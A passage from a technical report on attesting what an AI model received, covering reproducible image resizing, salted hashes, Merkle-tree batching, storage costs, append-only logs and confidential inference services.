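The receipt therefore has to identify the exact software version, the kernel, the target size, the edge handling and the JPEG decoder. The auditor needs that same version, perhaps years later, so the company should archive the software as well as its hash. If a step runs on a graphics processor, the hardware may matter too, because some calculations round differently on different chips. An auditor who gets a different hash can still compare the two images. If no pixel differs by more than a level or two, rounding is a more likely explanation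 than tampering.

Some steps can't be repeated reliably. For example, a model that transcribes a receipt or summarises an old conversation may produce different words each time. The company then has to keep the output, and the attestation shows only that this output existed at the time and who vouched for it.

### Privacy and storage

A hash of personal data can reveal the data if it has few possible values. Suppose an outsider obtains the hash of a short expense note and knows everything in it except the amount. If the amount is at most 200 euros, there are only 20,000 possibilities, and a laptop can hash them all in well under a second. Guan warns of this problem and recommends adding a random nonce to the request before hashing. If the nonce is secret and 128 bits long, guessing is infeasible. The company has to store the nonce, since nobody can verify the hash without it.

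Batches raise a related concern because one signature may cover several employees' claims. Duddu and He arrange the entries in a Merkle tree. Software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, which the TEE signs. With four employees, each can verify their own entry using two other hashes. If every entry includes a random number, those hashes reveal nothing about the other claims.

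A SHA-256 hash takes up only 32 bytes, but the data it is computed from can be much larger. The receipt image a current Claude model receives contains 11 megabytes of uncompressed pixel data, so storing the images for 10,000 claims would take 110 gigabytes. If the company can repeat the resizing, it needs to keep only the original photographs and the receipts for the conversion. TokenProv's evidence for a request with eight model calls took up about 140 kilobytes, so 10,000 such requests would need about 1.4 gigabytes.

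Some systems record less to protect privacy. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes an assistant for shared screens that logs its decisions but not the text on the screen. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, which exposes any edited or reordered entry. But if someone deletes the most recent entries, the remaining chain still passes verification, and so does an empty log. Such a log also can't show what the model received, because the company no longer has the content to compare with a hash.

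A missing end of a log is easier to detect if another organisation holds a copy of the latest hash. Bicakci recommends a public log where people can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for records of AI decisions, cites the internet specification RFC 9943, which describes services that register signed statements and issue receipts for them. The company could register one hash per day covering all of that day's claims, without sending the service their content. If the company later removed an inconvenient claim, the remaining claims would no longer match the registered hash.

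### What a customer can get today

Commercial services already use secure hardware, mainly to keep data confidential. According to Bicakci, Microsoft Azure's confidential inference service runs a language model inside a TEE and publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference that also protects the customer's prompts. An attested list of approved software supports part of the fifth entry because it identifies the programs that processed a request. The service would also have to sign a hash of the customer's input to identify that input.

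Ordinary APIs give customers some unsigned evidence of what the model received, such as the input-token count and the fetched web text that Anthropic's API returns. Customers can use the count to check roughly whether an image was resized, but they can't use it to confirm the content, because an image showing 34.50 has the same count as an image of the same size showing 84.50.

Without the provider's help, the company can render and resize the pages itself, stay within the published limits and save the exact request. This gives it strong evidence up to the point where the request leaves its network. After that, it relies on the provider's documentation and good faith. To get evidence of what the model received now, it could run an open model in a TEE that it rents or owns, as Duddu and He did, though that model may be less capable than the best commercial ones.
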